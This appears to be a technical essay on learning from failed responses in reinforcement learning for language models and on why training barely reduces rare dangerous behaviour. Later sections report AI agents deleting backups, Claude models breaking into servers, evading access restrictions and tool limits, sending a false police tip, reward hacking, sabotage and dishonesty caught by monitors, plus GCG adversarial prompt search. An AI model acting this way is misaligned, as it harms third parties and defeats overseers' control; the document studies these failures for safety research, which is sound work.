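The success rate determines how often failures on a problem can change the model, but failures on the same problem may still differ in value. One may be a good solution with a single slip at the end, while another is gibberish. Some may come from an older version of the model, and some may be right answers that the checker rejected by mistake.

### Near misses

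Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the value of wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on right answers to school science questions and another copy on wrong answers. They then scored each option of a new question by

log π⁺(answer) − log π⁻(answer)

where π⁺ is the copy trained on right answers and π⁻ the copy trained on wrong ones. An option therefore scores badly if the second copy would be likely to write it.

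Mistral-7B got 60 percent of the test questions right before any training, 66 percent after training on 6,615 right answers, and 81 percent when the researchers also subtracted the second copy's scores. Much of the gain came suddenly, with nearly 15 points added by going from 64 wrong answers to 128. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge, since so few wrong answers can't have taught it much science.

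The wrong answers used in training also varied in how wrong they were. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", whose right answer is "table salt", a near miss was "salt water". An irrelevant answer, taken from another science question, was "reduce the energy requirements". An unrelated answer, from a different test, was "is playing the piano". Near misses helped most, but even unrelated answers raised accuracy to 70 percent. This may be because a copy trained on unrelated answers learns how common a phrase is regardless of the question, so subtracting that copy corrects for the model's preference for common phrases.

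Unlike a penalty in reinforcement learning, this method trains both copies by imitation and applies the subtraction only when scoring the options. The wrong options may also share a style that the second copy learns to recognize, which would help on a multiple-choice test but not when writing answers.

Di and colleagues used near misses in training. They first trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions by running GRPO with a reversed reward. A wrong answer in the proper format earned 1 point, plus bonuses for reasoning that two other models rated highly. A right answer earned at most a small bonus, and a badly formatted one earned −1, so the model couldn't succeed by writing something unreadable. In one example, a network trained to rate solutions gave the convincing wrong solution 3.34, a correct one 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one −3.13.

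The researchers then used DPO to further train models that had already been through GRPO, pairing each model's own right answers with convincing wrong ones. This improved the average score of all three models they tested, which no other source of wrong answers did. The gain was modest, at 2.03 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### When a near miss pulls down the right answer

A nearly correct math solution shares most of its text with a correct one, and GRPO penalizes all of it. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting the odd prime numbers below 30, of which there are nine. One failed solution gets nearly every step right, including the list of primes, but it stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8.

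In one experiment, researchers sampled eight answers to a question, made one GRPO update, and measured how much the probability of the right answers had changed, resetting the model before each new question. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the right answers to many questions became less likely. When failures weren't penalized, the probability of right answers usually increased much more. The gains were smallest when the failures were nearly correct or had the right answer in the wrong format.

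The apple problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the model starts with 3 + 2 = 5 half the time, and then subtracts the last apple 80 percent of the time and adds it 20 percent of the time. It reaches the right answer by this route 40 percent of the time. With a learning rate of 1, one penalty on the wrong answer raises the chance of subtracting to 95 percent but cuts the chance of the first step to 27 percent, so the chance of the right answer falls to 26 percent. If the model instead took the first step 99 percent of the time, the same penalty would hardly affect that step, and the chance of the right answer would rise from 79 to 94 percent.

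In GRPO, rewards for successes usually offset the penalties on steps they share with failures. The offset can fail when the failures overlap more strongly with a right answer than the successes do. Deng and colleagues therefore estimate how much penalizing each token of a failure would lower the probability of the right answers in its group, and weaken the penalty on the tokens where it would lower it most. In the prime number example, these tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a right answer also needs.

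On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average over five mathematics tests was 39.8 percent when training on successes alone, 41.1 with GRPO and 41.9 with the weakened penalties. So failures helped overall, even though their penalties held back some right answers. Most of the 0.8-point gain from weakening the penalties comes from one extra problem on AIME 2024. In four other comparisons, weakening them gained between 0.9 and 2.4 points over GRPO.

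The damage can also build up during a run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that learn to answer questions with a search engine. As training went on, more of the failed attempts began with a good search. By step 140, the first search in about 60 percent of failed attempts found the same documents as a successful attempt, but training still penalized it. The probability the model assigned to successful attempts began to fall slowly at about step 60, while the reward was still rising. After step 120 it fell faster, and training collapsed.

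Under their theorem, this harm occurs when the failures resemble right answers and the model gives them low probability. Low probability matters because an update changes the logit of an unlikely token more. As the model's answers became less probable, the penalties had more effect, which lowered the probabilities further. Adding a term that counteracts drops in probability prevented the collapse and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 37 percent relative to GRPO.

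Training on a near miss helps at the step where the answer goes wrong but harms the correct steps before it. The wrong answers in Hamdan and Yuret's study were only a few words long, so they contained no correct steps for training to damage.

### Imitating wrong solutions

A model might even benefit from imitating a failed solution if most of the solution's steps are good. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write solutions to mathematics problems, then fine-tuned other models to imitate only the right solutions, only the wrong ones, or both. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B in percent.

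| Solutions imitated | Mathematics | General reasoning | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Right | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Wrong | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Both | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |

Models trained on wrong solutions to mathematics problems did as well in mathematics as models trained on right ones, and much better in general reasoning, which the training problems did not cover. All five models showed this advantage. In the reverse experiment, models learned to imitate solutions to general questions and then took mathematics tests. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.1 percent after training on wrong solutions and 50.4 percent after training on right ones, but wrong solutions made little difference at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

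Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit to the variety of wrong solutions, which keeps the model from memorizing the few templates that right solutions tend to follow. But some of the gap may come from answer format. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 0.5 percent on the harder MMLU-Pro. That is far worse than guessing, so the model probably wasn't giving answers the scoring program could read. Qwen2.5-7B's largest gap between right and wrong solutions was also on MMLU-Pro.

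The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions by type of error. It put 2,599 of them, or 71 percent, in a category called "Evaluation System", compared with 195 under logic and 27 under calculation. The category's name suggests that the grading was at fault. If so, the checker rejected many sound solutions, which would make it less surprising that imitating them helped. Penalizing them would then have taught the model to avoid good reasoning.

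### Failures from another policy

Penalizing a failure that the current policy would almost never produce can still change the policy a lot, even though that failure has almost no probability to lose. Suppose the policy assigns 60 percent probability to a wrong answer A, 10 percent to the right answer B, and 29.9 and 0.1 percent to two more wrong answers, C and D. With a learning rate of 1 and a baseline of 1, a penalty on D frees almost no probability, but it raises the logits of the other answers in proportion to their probabilities. A rises to 68 percent and B falls to 6.9 percent. After five penalties on D, A has 97 percent and B has 0.4 percent.

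In on-policy training, the model would sample D only once in 1,000 attempts, and failures on A would offset the effect. But the trainer can use a stored failure any number of times.

Failures from outside the model can still help when the training method limits their effect. Di and colleagues took wrong solutions from a separate model, but DPO's updates shrink as the gap between the accepted and rejected answers widens. The wrong solutions written on request for easy problems were grouped with six right answers.

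Trainers often reuse old responses because generating new ones is slow. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied how to set the baseline V when the trainer doesn't correct for responses having come from an older policy. They prove that training improves the policy if V is below the expected reward. A higher baseline, which puts more weight on failures, has no such guarantee.

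A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose an old policy produced wrong answer A 30 percent of the time, right answer B 40 percent and wrong answer C 30 percent. The current policy strongly prefers A, with 90 percent, and gives B and C 5 percent each. The average push on the logit of answer y is

μ(y)(r(y) − V) − π(y)(0.4 − V)

where μ is the old policy, π is the current one, and 0.4 is the success rate of the stored responses.

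| Responses | Baseline V | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 0.3 | −0.180 | +0.275 | −0.095 |
| Stored | 0.4 | −0.120 | +0.240 | −0.120 |
| Stored | 1 | +0.240 | +0.030 | −0.270 |
| Fresh | 1 | −0.045 | +0.048 | −0.003 |

Failure-only training (a baseline of 1) on the stored failures raises the policy's probability of the wrong answer A even further. This happens because each penalty on C raises the probability of A, and the stored data contain far more failures on C than the current policy would produce. Training on fresh samples with the same baseline would lower the probability of A.

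The threshold for V in Arnal and colleagues' theorem is the success rate of the stored responses. Successes have more total weight than failures exactly when V is below this threshold. A group-average baseline makes the two weights equal, so it is at the threshold, where the guarantee ends.

Arnal and colleagues confirmed their analysis on a simulated bandit and on language models trained to reason. They conclude that on-policy training can safely use both successes and failures, while training on old responses works better with more weight on successes. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared their method, which uses a lower baseline, with GRPO on old samples. Their method averaged 48.4 percent over seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.4 percent for GRPO, but it did worse on all three competition tests, scoring 14.2 percent on AIME 2025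 compared with GRPO's 18.5 percent.

### A lower baseline as caution

Lowering the baseline from the average reward r̄ by an amount δ adds one term to the update for each response:

(r − r̄ + δ) s(y) = (r − r̄) s(y) + δ s(y)

The added term averages to zero on fresh samples, because the score s(y) does, but on stored responses it makes the model imitate the old policy, including its failures. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) attributes the benefit of the lower baseline to this imitation, which keeps the model close to the policy that produced the data.

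In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) connect this restraint to caution about untested responses. A model that learns from stored responses has no evidence about responses the old policy never produced, so it may overestimate how good they are. They show that, under certain conditions, lowering the baseline is equivalent to playing against an opponent who picks the least favourable rewards that still fit the data. The model then gains nothing from moving to responses that look good only because they are untested.

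Lowering the baseline reduces how much the data must cover. With the group-average baseline, the guarantee requires stored responses that cover every policy the model might learn. With the lower baseline, the model does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The baseline only has to drop by a small amount, δ, which shrinks as data accumulate. With eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, the formula gives a δ of about 0.004. The proofs also require a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which Arnal and colleagues treated only as an extension, so the result doesn't fully explain their experiments.

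### Failures that become more remote

Each time a model trains on the same successful response, that response becomes more likely, which leaves less to gain from the next update. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang et al., 2026) proves that repeatedly penalizing a failed response works differently, because each penalty is at least as strong as the last even though the response has become less likely.

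How strongly a failure pushes on a policy depends on the type of policy. A robot controller may choose an action from a bell curve around a preferred value. The push from a failed action then grows without limit as its distance from that value increases, so a failure ten standard deviations away pushes five times as hard as a failure two away. In a softmax policy, the push on the failed option's logit can't exceed the size of the advantage times the learning rate. But it stays near that limit however unlikely the option becomes, and the probability the option loses shifts to the other options.

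Huo and colleagues tested this with a simulated bell-curve policy. Training still collapsed when they removed the penalties on nearby failures, but it recovered when they removed or capped the penalties on distant ones. Giving failures moderate weight also worked better than training on successes alone, though they had designed the task so that nearby failures pointed toward the best action. With more weight, the policy overshot and its reward fell.

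Their remedy keeps the full penalty on failures within a threshold distance and reduces it exponentially beyond that. They measure distance by −log π(y), so for a language model, the penalty shrinks past the threshold as the failed response becomes less likely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* uses a related rule, in which a failed response that has become a tenth as likely since it was sampled gets a tenth of the penalty weight.

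Huo and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters on a fixed set of right and wrong answers to Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a given number. Their method reached a pass@8 of 15.7 percent, compared with 14.0 for training on successes alone and 14.2 for reducing every penalty equally. Each figure is the best from a search over settings, with two runs per setting, so the margin could partly be luck. But the difference is in the same direction as in the simulation, which suggests that old failures do harm mainly when the model is already unlikely to repeat them.

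Distance can also upset the balance between successes and failures. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that when generation and training run separately, the two can contribute unequally to the loss even if their advantages sum to zero. Each response's contribution is its advantage multiplied by its average negative log-probability, which is larger for responses to which the current model assigns a lower probability.

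### When only the rejections are reliable

All of this assumes that answers marked as failures are actually wrong. For programs, this is often true. A program that gives the wrong output on a single test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may fail on a test nobody ran. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this for several checkers in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. The programming sets have a few public tests and a larger hidden set. CodeContests, for example, averages about two public tests per problem and 12 in total. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B before training.

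| Checker and task | Accepted responses that were wrong | Wrong responses that it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 21% | 91% |
| Public tests, LiveCodeBench | 24% | 89% |
| Public tests, TACO | 65% | 88% |
| Format and domain rules, ZebraLogic puzzles | 73% | 35% |
| The model itself, OlympiadBench | 46% | 13% |

With Qwen3-8B included, between 20 and 67 percent of the programs that passed were wrong. GRPO therefore rewards many wrong answers, and it may teach the model to write programs that pass the public tests without solving the problem. Every rejection by the public tests or the puzzle rules was correct, as were 96 percent of the model's rejections of its own answers.

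Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, therefore learns only from rejected responses. It starts from a loss that other researchers developed to make models forget unwanted material:

(2/β) log(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ = log π(y) − log π₀(y)

Here π₀ is the model before training. The strength of the penalty is 2σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function. It starts at 1, when Δ is zero, and falls as the response becomes less likely than it was under π₀. With their β of 0.1, the penalty falls to about half strength once the response is 22,000 times less likely. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that is an average drop of only 1 percent in the probability of each token.

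NOPO then multiplies each penalty by the share of accepted responses in the group. If the checker accepts 4 of 16 responses, each of the 12 failures has a weight of 0.25. If it accepts 12, each of the 4 failures has a weight of 0.75. The total weight is 3 in both cases. An all-failure group has a weight of zero because it contains no evidence of a better alternative, so NOPO skips it, whereas NGRPO and NAPO penalize such groups. NOPO's weights equal the size of Dr. GRPO's penalties, so at the start of training NOPO is Dr. GRPO without its rewards for successes.

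They compared NOPO with GRPO and with Zhu and colleagues' method, which weights successes a tenth as much as failures. The table shows the average pass@16 across the five tasks, in percent.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.85 | 44.94 |
| GRPO | 48.93 | 48.27 |
| Successes weighted 0.1 | 50.69 | 48.84 |
| NOPO | 52.86 | 52.13 |

The test used the same problems as training, though training used only the incomplete checks. The gains also carried over to new problems. After training on CodeContests with NOPO, Qwen3-4B averaged 29.5 percent on three other programming sets. With GRPO, it averaged 23.3 percent, slightly below the untrained model's 23.7. Removing the group weight lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 49.35.

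GRPO was better for a single attempt. On CodeContests, its pass@1 was 37.2 percent, compared with 26.9 for NOPO and 25.0 for the untrained model. With 512 attempts, NOPO reached 67.0 percent, while GRPO reached only 48.5, less than the untrained model's 51.1. NOPO is therefore the better choice for a user who can run many programs through a full set of tests. Training on failures was still unstable with NOPO. Entropy could grow uncontrollably in long runs, so for every method that relied mainly on failures, the researchers used the last checkpoint from before that happened.

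It is less clear that unreliable successes explain the gain. Zhu and colleagues found in mathematics that training that emphasizes failures also improves pass@k at high k when the checker is accurate. If wrongly accepted programs were the main problem, NOPO's advantage over GRPO should be largest where they are most common. For Qwen3-4B, the advantage was 6.7 points on CodeContests, where 21 percent of accepted programs were wrong, but only 3.6 on TACO, where 65 percent were. There is still some direct evidence for the explanation, because on CodeContests GRPO raised the share of wrong programs among those that passed, while NOPO lowered it from 20.7 to 16.6 percent. Comparing the two methods with complete tests would help settle the question.

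NOPO's advantage over GRPO depended more on how many wrong answers the checker caught. On OlympiadBench, where the models rejected only 9 to 13 percent of their own wrong answers, NOPO scored 0.9 points higher with one model and 0.5 lower with the other. A checker that missed most dangerous behaviour would likewise leave training with too few failures to learn from, even if the few rejections it made were trustworthy.

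Many mathematics checkers have the opposite weakness. A program that compares the final answer with a known one seldom accepts a wrong answer, though it may accept a right one reached by faulty reasoning. But it may reject a right answer written in an unexpected format, as in one of Deng and colleagues' examples. With such a checker, learning only from failures would discard the successes, which are the more trustworthy examples.

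## Why does ordinary training barely touch rare dangerous behaviour?

Even a perfect checker can only reject responses that the model produces. In Zhu and colleagues' runs on mathematics, each batch held 8,192 responses, eight for each of 1,024 prompts. The table shows how often a training step of that size would contain an unwanted behaviour, and how often it would occur in 100 million responses to users.

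| Behaviour rate ε | Occurrences per training step | Average wait | Occurrences in 100 million responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.2 steps | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.082 | 12 steps | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0082 | 122 steps | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000082 | 12,207 steps | 1 |

The agent that deletes the backups is in the second row. A run of 200 steps produces 1.6 million responses and has a 19 percent chance of containing no example of a behaviour in the third row. Tests before release are usually even smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day.

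### What a clean sample proves

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction ε of responses, the chance that n independent responses contain no example of it is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when ε is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a tester who sees no example in n responses can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n.

After 8,192 clean responses, the rate could still be 1 in 2,700, or about 37,000 occurrences in 100 million responses. After 1.6 million clean responses, the upper limit is still about 180 occurrences. The tester would need 300 million clean responses to lower that limit to one.

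The calculation also assumes a fixed policy and prompts like those in deployment. The policy changes at every training step, so clean batches from early in a run don't put an upper bound on the finished model's rate of dangerous behaviour. Users may send prompts that the testers never thought of.

### Each tenfold cut takes ten times as long

Suppose a single logit θ controls the behaviour, so that ε = σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function. The model gets a reward of 0 when it shows the behaviour and 1 otherwise, which makes the success rate 1 − ε. With learning rate η, the average REINFORCE update is

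Δθ = −η ε(1 − ε)

A small change in θ changes ε by ε(1 − ε) times as much. When ε is small, the change per step is therefore

Δε ≈ −η ε²

The rate appears twice because the model seldom samples the behaviour, and because a given push on the logit removes a fixed share of a probability that is already small. Solving for the rate after t steps gives

1/εₜ ≈ 1/ε₀ + ηt

The average number of responses between occurrences, 1/ε, therefore grows by only η per step. With η = 1, training needs 900 steps to cut the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Each further tenfold cut takes ten times as many steps as the last, so going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million takes 900,000 steps.

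The same slowdown occurs with individual samples. With a baseline of 1, each time the agent deletes the backups, training makes another deletion about 2.7 times less likely. If the probability starts at 1 in 100,000, it falls to 1 in 272,000 after the first deletion, 1 in 739,000 after the second and 1 in 2 million after the third. Those three deletions take about 1.1 million attempts on average, and the fourth takes another 2 million.

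Success-only training has the same average update, so it is just as slow. GRPO is only slightly faster. A lone deletion in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65, so 1/ε grows about 2.65 times as fast, but still linearly.

Training is slow to remove rare dangerous behaviour because it maximizes average reward. If the agent stopped deleting backups altogether, its success rate would rise by 0.001 percentage points. Improving its ordinary work by 0.1 percentage points would raise the average reward 100 times as much.

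### Importance weighting leaves the push as small as before

A trainer could produce more deletions by sampling from an altered policy μ that deletes the backups half the time, then correct for the change. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use this correction, called importance sampling, on a model's inputs. For responses, it says that

ε = average over samples from μ of [π(y)/μ(y)] × B(y)

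where π is the original policy and B(y) is 1 if response y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

If all deletions are over-represented equally, each gets a weight of ε/0.5, or 2ε. Half the samples are deletions, so the average push on the logit is 0.5 × 2ε = ε, as before.

Sampling from the altered policy makes the estimate of the average push more precise. Under ordinary sampling, the push from one response has a variance of about ε, so estimating the average to within 10 percent takes about 100/ε responses, or 10 million for the deleted backups. With the altered policy, the variance is about ε² and 100 responses are enough. But the average push is still tiny, and with η = 1 it moves the logit by only 0.00001 per step. The next tenfold cut in the behaviour's rate therefore still takes 900,000 steps, although each step needs far fewer responses.

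Leaving out the weights would raise the average push to about 0.5. But training would no longer follow the gradient of the original policy's success rate, and would run the off-policy risks that Arnal and colleagues describe.

### Changing the objective

Minimising the logarithm of the rate, ln ε, gives a larger push. The gradient of ln ε is the gradient of ε divided by ε, so the average push is about η however rare the behaviour is. Each step then reduces the rate by the same factor. MaxRL similarly uses a logarithm to give more weight to hard problems.

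Another option is to weight failures by severity. If the penalty for the behaviour is C points instead of one, the average push is C times as large. The table compares the objectives with η = 1 and C = 1,000.

| Objective | Average push | Steps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Steps from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | Variance of the push from one response, at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
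| Average reward | ε | 90,000 | 900,000 | 0.00001 |
| Severity weight of 1,000 | 1,000ε | 90 | 900 | 10 |
| Logarithm of the rate | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 100,000 |

Severity weighting speeds up every stage a thousandfold, but each tenfold cut in the failure rate still takes ten times as long as the last. The logarithm removes that slowdown. Neither reduces the noise relative to the average push, because the variance is 1/ε times the square of that push in all three rows.

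The step counts for the logarithm are calculated as if the trainer knew the average push. With ordinary samples, a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses would be absent from about 121 of every 122 steps. On the remaining step, the logit would fall by 122, which could wreck a real network. If the trainer capped the push at 1 to prevent this, the average would drop to 1/122 per step and again shrink along with ε. The objective becomes practical when combined with importance weighting. If half the samples show the behaviour, the variance is about 1 however rare the behaviour is, but the trainer needs a way to produce those samples.

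Severity weighting can also disrupt the rest of training by adding variance to the updates. Suppose successes and failures have scores with the same mean squared length, E. Ordinary marks with a baseline at the success rate add at most 0.25E to the variance of an update from one response. A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses and has a severity weight of 1,000 adds about E, four times that maximum, even though it appears only once in 122 steps.

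GRPO mostly removes the extra weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has four right answers with a reward of 1, three wrong answers with a reward of 0 and one deletion with a reward of −1,000. The deletion gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would get with a reward of −1 if the other seven answers had equal rewards. The right answers get +0.379 and the wrong ones +0.376, so the large penalty also removes nearly all the difference between them.

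The choice between the two objectives depends on how severe the harm is. In 100 million responses, a cut from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 prevents 900,000 occurrences, while a cut from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion prevents 0.9. Both cuts improve the logarithmic objective equally. That makes sense if even one occurrence would be intolerable, but for lesser harms it can direct training toward reductions that hardly matter. Severity weighting keeps the objective proportional to expected harm, provided someone can quantify the harm.

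### How training on other prompts changes the rate

These calculations assume that a single logit controls the behaviour and that no other training affects that logit. In a real network, the rate could fall faster or more slowly. For example, if each of 1,000 kinds of prompt had its own logit, each logit would receive a thousandth of the samples, and 1/ε would grow a thousandth as fast.

Because behaviours share parameters, training on common mistakes can also make a rare one less likely. Suppose the agent trains on mistakes such as deleting temporary files without asking, and this lowers the logit for deleting backups by 0.001 per step. Once ε, the probability of deleting backups, is well below 0.001, this indirect effect outweighs the effect of training on backup deletions themselves, and each further tenfold reduction in ε takes about 2,300 steps. The probability can then fall by a large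 factor without the agent ever deleting the backups in training.

Training on other tasks can also make the behaviour more likely. If it raises the behaviour's logit by 0.0001 per step, this offsets the downward push at a rate of 1 in 10,000 when η = 1. More training won't bring the rate below that level, and a behaviour that started at 1 in 100,000 becomes ten times as common. Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in its training tasks, could have this effect. Park (2026), in the Korean summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, relays Anthropic's explanation that a model rewarded for a workaround in training may apply it elsewhere.

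Some evidence suggests that training for good behaviour can generalise helpfully. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. One cause was what the company calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task. Adding more training environments aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic also found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training continued. The company found no single root cause.

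### Estimating rates too low to sample

Sampling a response shows only whether a behaviour occurred that time, but the model's token probabilities give the exact chance that it will produce a specific text, even when that chance is tiny. Jones and colleagues used this to calculate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces a given harmful output. They did this for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each.

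A few prompts often carry most of the risk, so the researchers forecast the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Their method takes the ten highest values in a small test set and fits a straight line between ln n and

−ln(−ln Q(n))

Suppose one prompt in 100 has more than a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful response, and one in 1,000 has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance. If Q is the probability exceeded by one prompt in n, then −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If every further tenfold increase in n cuts it by another third, one prompt in 100,000 will have more than a 1.7 percent chance of producing a harmful response. A test of 1,000 prompts could easily produce no harmful responses and still provide this warning.

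When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of set sizes and models, 72 percent were. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution. Underestimates matter most because they can lead a developer to release a model too soon.

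They also calculated the chance that at least one of n responses shows the behaviour, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i. This can be high even when every pᵢ is tiny. With 100 million prompts at 1 in 100 million each, it is 63 percent.

The forecasts covered at most about three orders of magnitude, so applying them to billions of responses requires further extrapolation. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. People trying to misuse a model can break that assumption by changing their prompts when the first ones fail.

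In earlier work, Wu and Hilton estimated the chance that a random input makes a small model choose a particular token. They found the true rates by running 4.3 billion inputs, and these rates lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the tokens even once. The most accurate methods used importance sampling, with inputs chosen to make the target token more likely.

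Another of Wu and Hilton's methods works without any example of the rare output. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 inputs yield 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This was less accurate than importance sampling, but they think such methods could help when a search for examples fails. A trainer might also use gradient descent to reduce the estimate directly. They warn that when even one occurrence would be catastrophic, a developer can't rely on training alone to make the behaviour rare enough.

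Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate a small probability by multiplying larger ones. Their method, RARETRAP, scores responses by severity, keeps the prompts that gave the most severe ones, and searches variants of those prompts for worse responses. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four stages and 30 percent of the last set reach the target severity, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. RARETRAP produced estimates from as few as 200 responses.

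Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models for excessively long responses, and ten of them also for repetitive ones. Both behaviours come in degrees, so the search can move towards prompts that produce more of them. It couldn't do this for deleting the backups unless the tester could score how close the agent came. The prompts were also artificial, built from the token representations of another language model, and the researchers caution that the results don't estimate how common the behaviours are in deployment.

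*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding rare responses to a fixed prompt. The method cuts a response at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours the rare property. Reweighting the accepted responses then recovers their probability under the original model. The paper tests this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, estimating how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Applying the method to a large commercial model would take far more computing.

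### Rare situations

Running the same task many times can also reveal rare behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting software flaws to run commands on other people's servers, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around access restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Park, many of the cases came from evaluations in which Anthropic runs each task hundreds to thousands of times.

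In one case from July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). A test set of ordinary tasks would probably not include a police tip form.

Some published rates for such behaviour are low. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of third-party notes on an Anthropic safety report, lists monitoring results for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models in the October cases. The monitors detected it getting around restrictions in under 0.01 percent of its responses and being clearly dishonest in under 0.0002 percent. At those rates, 100 million responses could still include up to 10,000 cases of getting around restrictions and 200 of clear dishonesty, not counting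 any the monitors missed.

Behaviour that is rare on average can also be common in particular situations. For its September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other internal work. It found four break-in incidents involving seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. All four occurred in security exercises where the model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. When Anthropic recreated one such exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. For two newer models, the figure was about 30 percent.

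The average rate was low mainly because the situation was rare, and Anthropic's pre-release checks had never included it. Training that never presents the situation can't sample the failure, so any improvement must come from training on other tasks. If a trainer presented the situation to a model that failed in it 80 percent of the time, about 83 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure.

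## How can training get examples of dangerous behaviour that a model seldom shows?

If a trainer can recreate the situation in which a model misbehaves, as Anthropic did with its security exercise, ordinary sampling produces plenty of failures. Getting examples is harder when nobody knows which situation triggers the behaviour, or when the behaviour is rare in every situation.

### Searching for prompts

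Red teaming is the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. People can write such prompts, a second language model can learn to write them, or an algorithm can choose them token by token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for example, adds a string of tokens to a prompt and repeatedly replaces tokens in that string to make a chosen harmful response more likely. Once a search finds a prompt on which the agent deletes the backups one time in ten, GRPO can train on that prompt as usual.

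Testers build whole scenarios to elicit dangerous behaviour from agents. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which frontier models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. These are case studies, not training experiments, but a trainer could run a model in such scenarios to collect examples.

How much this search helps depends on whether the risk is concentrated in a few situations or spread across all tasks. Suppose the agent deletes the backups once in 100,000 tasks. The whole risk might come from the one task in 50,000 where the disk is full and the backup folder is named "old", with the agent deleting the backups in half of those cases. Finding that combination and training on it could remove most of the risk. If the chance is instead 1 in 100,000 on every task, a search may still find a strange string of tokens that raises the chance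 to one half, but training on that string may only teach the model to resist similar strings.

### Sampling failures on ordinary prompts

In the second case, the trainer would like to sample only responses that show the behaviour, in the proportions in which the model would produce them:

π(y | B) = π(y) B(y) / ε

As before, B(y) is 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average score of the sampled responses is ∇ε/ε, which is the gradient of ln ε. Penalising them all equally therefore minimises ln ε, the objective that avoids the slowdown at low rates.

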